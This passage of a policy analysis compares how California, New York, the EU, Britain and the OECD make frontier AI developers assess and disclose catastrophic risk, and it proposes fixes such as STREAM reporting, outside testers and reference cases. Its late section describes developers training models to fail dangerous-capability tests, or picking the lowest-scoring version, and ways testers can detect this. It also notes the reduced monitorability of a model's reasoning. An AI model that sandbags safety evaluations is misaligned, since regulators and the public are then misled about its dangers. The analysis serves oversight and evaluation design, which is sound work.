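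The California Legislature left the rest of the method to developers. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets its own thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluators or set a format for the summaries, and the developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things.

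For models that a developer uses internally, it sends the risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need the information may see them. The agency is legally required to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but not the risk summaries.

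From 2027 the agency must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The report covers only incidents and does not have to combine the risk assessments, so readers will not learn from it how much risk developers believe their internal models create, individually or in total. A dangerous model that has not yet caused an incident may not appear in it.

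The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The state can therefore punish a false claim without prescribing a method for assessing risk. But enforcing each developer's own framework gives developers a reason to be vague. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" action than a promise to pause once its model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks.

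### Other American arrangements

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own framework, but two developers could both pass such an audit after measuring risk in incompatible ways.

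The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no federal regulator a right to see developers' risk estimates. The federal government also has less money than Britain for testing models itself. The US counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

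### Voluntary cooperation in Britain

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a post titled *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the challenges facing developers of these models. The institute cannot require developers to follow such advice or to let it test their models. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Anthropic did not give the institute access to the model Mythos 5.1 before its release.

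The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined these arrangements in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release.

AI developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. However, the committee's evidence showed that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept and a new regulator to enforce that decision.

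The government had not adopted this plan by the end of November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international safeguards that would let independent experts assess how well companies manage risk. The AI Security Institute is expected to propose international technical standards, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Such standards could cover how developers measure risk.

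### The OECD's common questionnaire

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in their Hiroshima process. Participating companies answer the same questions, but they choose their own methods. Asked how it tests for dangerous capabilities, one company might describe a week of automated tests and another might describe three months of work by outside experts. A reader could tell that the second company did more, but not which company's model is more dangerous.

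### Common headings, different measurements

All these arrangements standardise what developers disclose more than how they measure risk. In the EU, a developer's Model Report must cover a long list of subjects, from elicitation to the reasons for release. The rules on measurement mostly describe qualities such as rigour, rather than prescribing a procedure. The Code requires tests to be reproducible, which is close to repeatability: others must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and test conditions. Another developer using its own code and scenarios could still get a different result for an equally risky model.

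There are exceptions. California has a common severity threshold and part of a common baseline, and the EU Code describes a common attacker for security. The AI Act also compares models across companies to decide which ones it covers, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That comparison covers what models can do, but not their safeguards or how many people might misuse them.

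Disclosure is also only partly standardised, since developers can write long or short summaries under the same heading, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the EU Code's requirements. Such a comparison shows, for example, which companies report adjusting the computing budget. But, as with the scores for safety frameworks, a careful company that publishes little may look worse than it is.

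### The case for letting developers choose

Nobody yet knows which method a regulator should prescribe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature". The Forum is an industry body whose members would have to follow any prescribed method, so they have an interest in saying this, but the evidence on harnesses and refusals supports the claim.

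The American Enterprise Institute argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A government witness similarly told a UK parliamentary committee that static regulation may not suit AI.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a way to learn. It argues that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Under SB 53, companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. One of the paper's thirteen writers now works at Anthropic and another at the Californian agency that receives the reports, though these affiliations don't affect whether the argument is sound.

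Differences between AI systems are another reason for caution, since prescribed assumptions gave a misleading result for models A and B. The developers' own figures could have been much more accurate, if the developers were honest and had good data.

### The case against

AI developers have an incentive to report low risk, because a low estimate lets them release a model sooner or spend less on safeguards. Banks have a similar incentive, but their supervisors can check estimates against a benchmark, which AI regulators don't have.

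Some of the choices are also value judgements. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes on its biology tests. It is defensible to judge that overstating a model's ability is better than understating it, but the company could not have settled that question with better science. The same is true of how much risk to accept. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it does not control and that are "not easily comparable". The Code requires developers to justify their risk tiers but does not define an adequate justification. More outside evaluators would not solve this if they judge each model by its developer's own standards.

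The immaturity of the science is a strong argument against prescribing values for uncertain quantities, such as how many people will attempt an attack or what share of attempts a filter will stop. It is a weaker argument against prescribing common definitions. California could set a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries without first settling how to test a model, and a regulator could define "unlikely" in the same way. If no method is reliable enough to prescribe, a developer that relies on an existing method also has little basis for confidence that its model's risk is acceptable.

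Letting developers try different methods can help regulators learn which ones work, but only if someone compares the results. The AI Office is in the best position to do this in Europe, because it receives nearly complete reports from every company that has signed the Code. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive non-public summaries of internal risks. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires these offices to compare what they receive.

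## What would make developers' results more comparable, and at what cost?

Differences in how AI developers apply a method are easier to reduce than a poor fit between the method and what it is used to assess. A regulator could start reducing these differences by asking developers to describe exactly what they did, without prescribing any method.

### Fuller reporting

Most leading developers publish a model report, also called a system card, when they release a major model. It describes their safety tests and is separate from the report that the EU Code requires them to send to the AI Office. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what the public report should include about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. STREAM stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports.

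STREAM is a checklist of 28 questions. They cover which threat a test is relevant to, how its questions and marking work, which version of the model the developer tested and with which safeguards, how uncertain the scores are, how well people do on the same test, and what the developer concludes. Some of the questions are alternatives, such as those about human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to one test. If an answer could help an attacker, the developer may leave it out, provided it shows the answer to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

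Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people who wrote the standard, then used it to score model reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

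Each report contained details that the others left out. Together they at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no report met any of the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. Without a sample question, readers of the Opus 4 report could not tell whether Anthropic's private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge required a model to recall facts or to plan.

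Omitting a comparison with human experts can change how dangerous a model looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement mattered. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

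All three developers used a version of SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI asked its models to pick the single correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

A reader who knows the format knows not to compare a 59 from one version with a 44 from the other. But the reader can't convert one score into the other, because the change of version lowered o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24. Fuller reporting therefore reveals differences in how developers applied the method but doesn't remove them. In simple cases, readers can correct for the differences themselves. For example, if a developer publishes the number of refusals, a reader can score them under a different rule.

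The scores are limited evidence about current practice because the three reports came out before the standard and the models are several generations old. OpenAI's report on Astra, with its two ways of counting refusals, already gives some of the detail that STREAM specifies. Scoring also took judgement. For most tests, two people scored independently, all three scorers then settled disagreements, and the companies could comment.

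Following STREAM would take developers modest extra work, since they already have most of the information, though they often write these reports in a hurry before a release. Publishing test questions can spoil a test if they end up in training data, but one sample question does little damage. STREAM's main weakness is that it covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could fully describe a badly designed test and meet most of the criteria.

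### One outside tester

If one organisation ran the tests on every model, readers would not have to allow for differences in method. Developers' own practices differ even on public benchmarks. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI for a long time reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic came to use all 500. A model that solves 382 of the 477 scores 80 per cent. On the full set it could score from 76 to 81 per cent, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

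An outside testing scheme could work in three steps:

1. At least a week before release, each developer gives the tester access to a nearly final version of its model.
2. The tester runs the same tests on every model, with one harness, one budget and one scoring rule. If a developer wants its own harness used as well, the tester runs both and labels the results.
3. The tester publishes the results on the day of release, whatever they are.

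To stay independent, the tester would need several funders, none of them indispensable, and no developers on its board. It would also have to check that the version it tested matches the public one, because late changes to safety training can alter how often a model refuses. It could do this by repeating a sample of the questions on the public version. Europe's car safety programme, Euro NCAP, has rated cars in common crash tests since 1997, although manufacturers do not have to take part.

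Testing by a single outsider can reveal differences that developers' own tests miss. In one small example, SecureBio found a 9-point gap between o3 and o1 using a harder version of a test on which OpenAI had found no difference. But an outsider may draw out less of a model's ability than its developer could, so results would still not be fully comparable. A common test also covers only part of a risk estimate.

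Governments already have bodies that could do this work. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), people in the industry doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but cannot require developers to give it access to their models. If developers can decline, the comparison will have gaps, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to decline.

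A law could close those gaps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined one in a 30 November post, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. His proposal would require independent safety tests, let the government block models it considers unsafe, and place outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'. Evaluators inside a company can learn far more about its models than a tester who has a week. Their findings would be comparable between companies only if all evaluators followed the same protocol, and they would be under pressure to adapt it to the company they knew.

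Mandatory testing also has drawbacks that fuller reporting avoids. It can delay a release, uses a lot of computing power, and gives more people access to a model that may be dangerous.

### Having every developer assess the same case

Supervisors learn how much banks' methods differ by asking many banks to value the same invented portfolio. A regulator could do this with AI developers by giving them all one reference case. The case could be a model that anyone can download, which each developer tests in its usual way. Or it could be a written file specifying a model's test scores, its safeguards and how the public will get access to it, from which each developer estimates the risk. Testing a shared model would compare whole assessments, including elicitation, while using a written file would compare only the steps after the test scores.

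Suppose developers X and Y assess the reference case independently. X expects 20 successful attacks a year and Y expects 200. X then reports 30 for its own model, and Y reports 150 for its own.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the reference case | 20 | 200 |
| Estimate for its own model | 30 | 150 |
| Own model relative to the reference case | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Y's model looks five times as risky as X's on the reported figures, but relative to the reference case, X's model is twice as risky as Y's. The second comparison is better if each developer is as cautious about its own model as about the reference case. That may not hold, because X has much to gain from a low estimate for its own model and nothing to gain from one for somebody else's. Like a hypothetical portfolio, a reference case also can't show whether the method fits a developer's own model poorly.

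Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on some of the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI cautioned that this was not a like-for-like comparison, because the companies had different access and each knew its own models best. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, proposed in September 2026 that rival developers test one another's models before release.

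Reciprocal testing can distinguish a strict tester from a bad model, much as Lauletta separated the effects of actuaries from those of pension plans by following plans that switched actuaries. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of a model's answers that a tester judges harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run by A's developer | 10 | 16 |
| Tests run by B's developer | 20 | 18 |

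If each developer published only the result for its own model, readers would see 10 for A and 18 for B. All four results show that the testers disagree about which model is worse, and that each model does relatively well on its own developer's tests. If this advantage is the same size for both models, it must be 4 points, because the two results from developers testing their own models total 28 and the other two total 36. Without the advantage, A would have scored 14 on its own developer's tests and B would have scored 22. B would then be 2 points worse than A whoever ran the tests, and the other 6 points of the 8-point published gap would arise because B's developer is the stricter tester.

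The calculation uses all four results, so none are left to check whether the home advantage is equal. Three developers would produce nine results, which is enough to check.

Government institutes that test AI models in several countries have also worked together to run shared tests on the same models. Their main aim was to improve the tests, not to rank the models. Differences between the institutes' results show where instructions leave too much to interpretation, as they did for banks, but don't show how much developers' results would differ.

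Reference cases need little secrecy, and developers could start using them before anyone agrees on a common method. But they take up time that skilled staff could spend on new models. Rivals who test each other's unreleased models also learn commercial secrets.

### Two figures from each developer

The remedies so far mainly deal with differences in how developers apply the method. To deal with misfit as well, a regulator could ask each developer for two risk estimates, one using common assumptions and one using its own, and an explanation of the gap. British pension funds already report on two bases, and ARC Prize publishes scores from two harnesses.

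The earlier example of models A and B shows what such a report could contain. Both succeed at 40 per cent of misuse tasks. The regulator's common assumptions are that there are 5,000 attempts a year and that safeguards let 10 per cent of them through.

| Successful attacks expected in a year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On the common assumptions | 200 | 200 |
| Developer's own number of attempts | 10,000 (× 2) | 2,000 (× 0.4) |
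| Developer's own share that gets through | 1% (× 0.1) | 100% (× 10) |
| On the developer's own assumptions | 40 | 800 |
| Evidence for the share that gets through | Outside testers sent 5,000 disguised requests and 50 got through | Anyone can run the model without filters |

The common figures show that any difference between the two models comes from the assumptions, not their test scores. The multipliers show which assumption matters most, and a regulator should examine that one first. Multipliers are better than differences here because their size doesn't depend on which assumption the developer changes first.

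The evidence has to be strong enough to justify departing from the common figure. With 50 successes in 5,000 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's figure is about 30 to 53 attacks a year. If the testers had sent only 100 requests and one had succeeded, the estimate would still be 40, but the interval would be 1 to 218. That interval includes the common figure of 200, so the regulator would have no good reason to accept 40 instead. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that real attackers are more inventive than the testers.

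Developers might replace a common assumption only when doing so lowers their estimate. If A's developer had used its own blocking rate but kept the common number of attempts, it would have reported 20 attacks instead of 40. The regulator should therefore ask for the developer's own value for every assumption, including values that raise the estimate.

This arrangement keeps a common figure without forcing anyone to rely on it. It takes more work, and readers may quote whichever figure suits their argument, as associations of American public pension plans feared would happen with the low-default-risk measure. Regulators also cannot use it to determine which figure is right. For AI risk estimates, it has only been proposed.

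### A list of judgement calls

Some differences between developers come from judgements about what matters, which evidence cannot settle. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. At each point, a developer would have to state what it decided and on what principle, but the Office would not prescribe the answer.

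OpenAI, for example, released Astra even though it reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It relied on the model's own alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better tests could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much loss is acceptable. Another developer might have held back a model with the same test results, and readers who saw only the results would not learn that the two companies had set different limits.

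STREAM mostly covers how a developer ran and interpreted a test. Martino Lena's list would also cover decisions outside the test, such as when to stop testing and whether to give an outside institute access. If every developer answered the same questions, the Office could see which answers are common and which developers regularly depart from them. The Office could draft a first version of the list from public documents and add a requirement for developers to answer it when the Code is next revised.

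The list would not reduce misfit or differences in application. It would be more useful for comparison if developers also had to report how the result changes under the main alternatives. For Astra's tacit knowledge test, such an entry would show that whether the model is above or below OpenAI's threshold depends on how refusals are counted.

Martino Lena chose disclosure because fixed standards may not keep up with the technology, but a list of choices to disclose can also go out of date. Developers will make new kinds of choices that the list does not mention, and they can answer the items it does mention with standard phrases. The AI Office would need enough staff to read the answers closely and notice both problems.

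### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an organisation that could put some of these remedies into practice. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in July 2026, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, and expected the industry to provide most of the money.

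Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 24 September). As of early December, there was no reliable report of a launch. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

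According to a fuller summary in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

SAFA's role would matter a great deal for comparability. If it ran the same tests on every member's models, it would remove most of the differences in how members apply the method in testing. If it only wrote standards, comparability would depend on how exact they were. Accrediting auditors would do the least, because two qualified auditors could each confirm that a company followed its own method, even if those methods differed.

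According to 李, the first round of assessments would also probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. The scheme might therefore not cover the comparison most likely to mislead, which is between a model behind filters and one that anyone can download.

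Companies that write a common method can choose assumptions that suit their own models. All three founders sell access to their leading models through services they control, so they have reason to favour a method that gives generous credit for filters. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. These objections are more about who writes the method than whether to have one. Giving smaller developers and outside experts votes on the assumptions would partly address them.

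It is also unclear what SAFA would add. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum and gave it the job of advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. To do more, SAFA would need power over its members, and the reports on the plan do not describe how it would enforce its standards.

The companies that signed the White House accord, including Meta, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies may therefore choose auditors before SAFA has accredited any, and auditors may start from internal standards that differ between companies.

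### Developers may train for the test

Developers can tailor their models to a fixed method. They want high scores on ordinary benchmarks but may want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score can spare them expensive safeguards. A developer could train its model to fail questions like those on the test without removing the underlying ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions testing of its diesel cars. They also cite evidence that AI companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and they worry that similar problems could arise with safety tests.

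Even without special training, a developer can get a lower score by testing several versions of a model and choosing the one that scores lowest. Suppose it has ten equally capable versions, and each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the ten scores will on average be about 4.6 points below the true level. The tester can remove this advantage by making the developer name one version before testing begins.

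Testers can keep some questions secret, replace the published ones regularly, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If other models do about equally well on both, but one model gets 20 per cent on the published questions and 45 per cent on the secret ones, its developer should explain the gap. Testing a version without refusal training also helps, but it does not protect against a developer that has trained the model to give wrong answers.

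Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder to check, because outsiders can't find faulty questions or see whether the questions favor one kind of model. Switching to new questions also interrupts comparisons over time unless the tester runs the old and new sets on some of the same models.

Developers that choose their own tests, as they do now, can pick ones on which their models already do well. This weakens the argument against a fixed test on the grounds that developers could train their models for it.

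### One flawed method repeats its error everywhere

If every developer uses the same method and the method misses a danger, every developer misses it. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and any method has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. In the first case, each developer uses a different method, and the methods fail independently. In the second, all five use a common method, which detects the danger in every model or in none. In the third, each developer uses both the common method and its own, and misses the danger only if both fail.

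| | Five different methods | One common method | Common method and own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of dangerous models missed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Chance of missing all five | 0.03% | 20% | 0.006% |

Using different methods for the five models does not reduce the average number missed, because each model still goes through only one assessment. It makes missing all five very unlikely, but missing at least one much more likely. A regulator should prefer the common method if it fears a disaster from any one model, but different methods if it thinks five simultaneous failures would be far more than five times as bad as one.

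Using different methods has a further benefit if developers share their results and somebody compares them. If one developer's method detects a danger, the other four can look for it in their own models. If all five used the same method and it missed the danger, none of them would be warned.

Developers' methods are also less independent than those in the example. The reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all relied on versions of the same virology test, so a fault in its questions could have affected all three. In that respect, moving to one official method would reduce variety less than it appears to.

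The last column of the table does best on every row, which supports keeping developers' own assessments alongside a common one. The table overstates the benefit of using both if they share a blind spot, for example because the same staff carry out both or because nobody has thought of a particular kind of attack. A regulator can look for shared blind spots by having an outside team assess a few models each year with a deliberately different method, and can then revise the common method to cover anything it missed.
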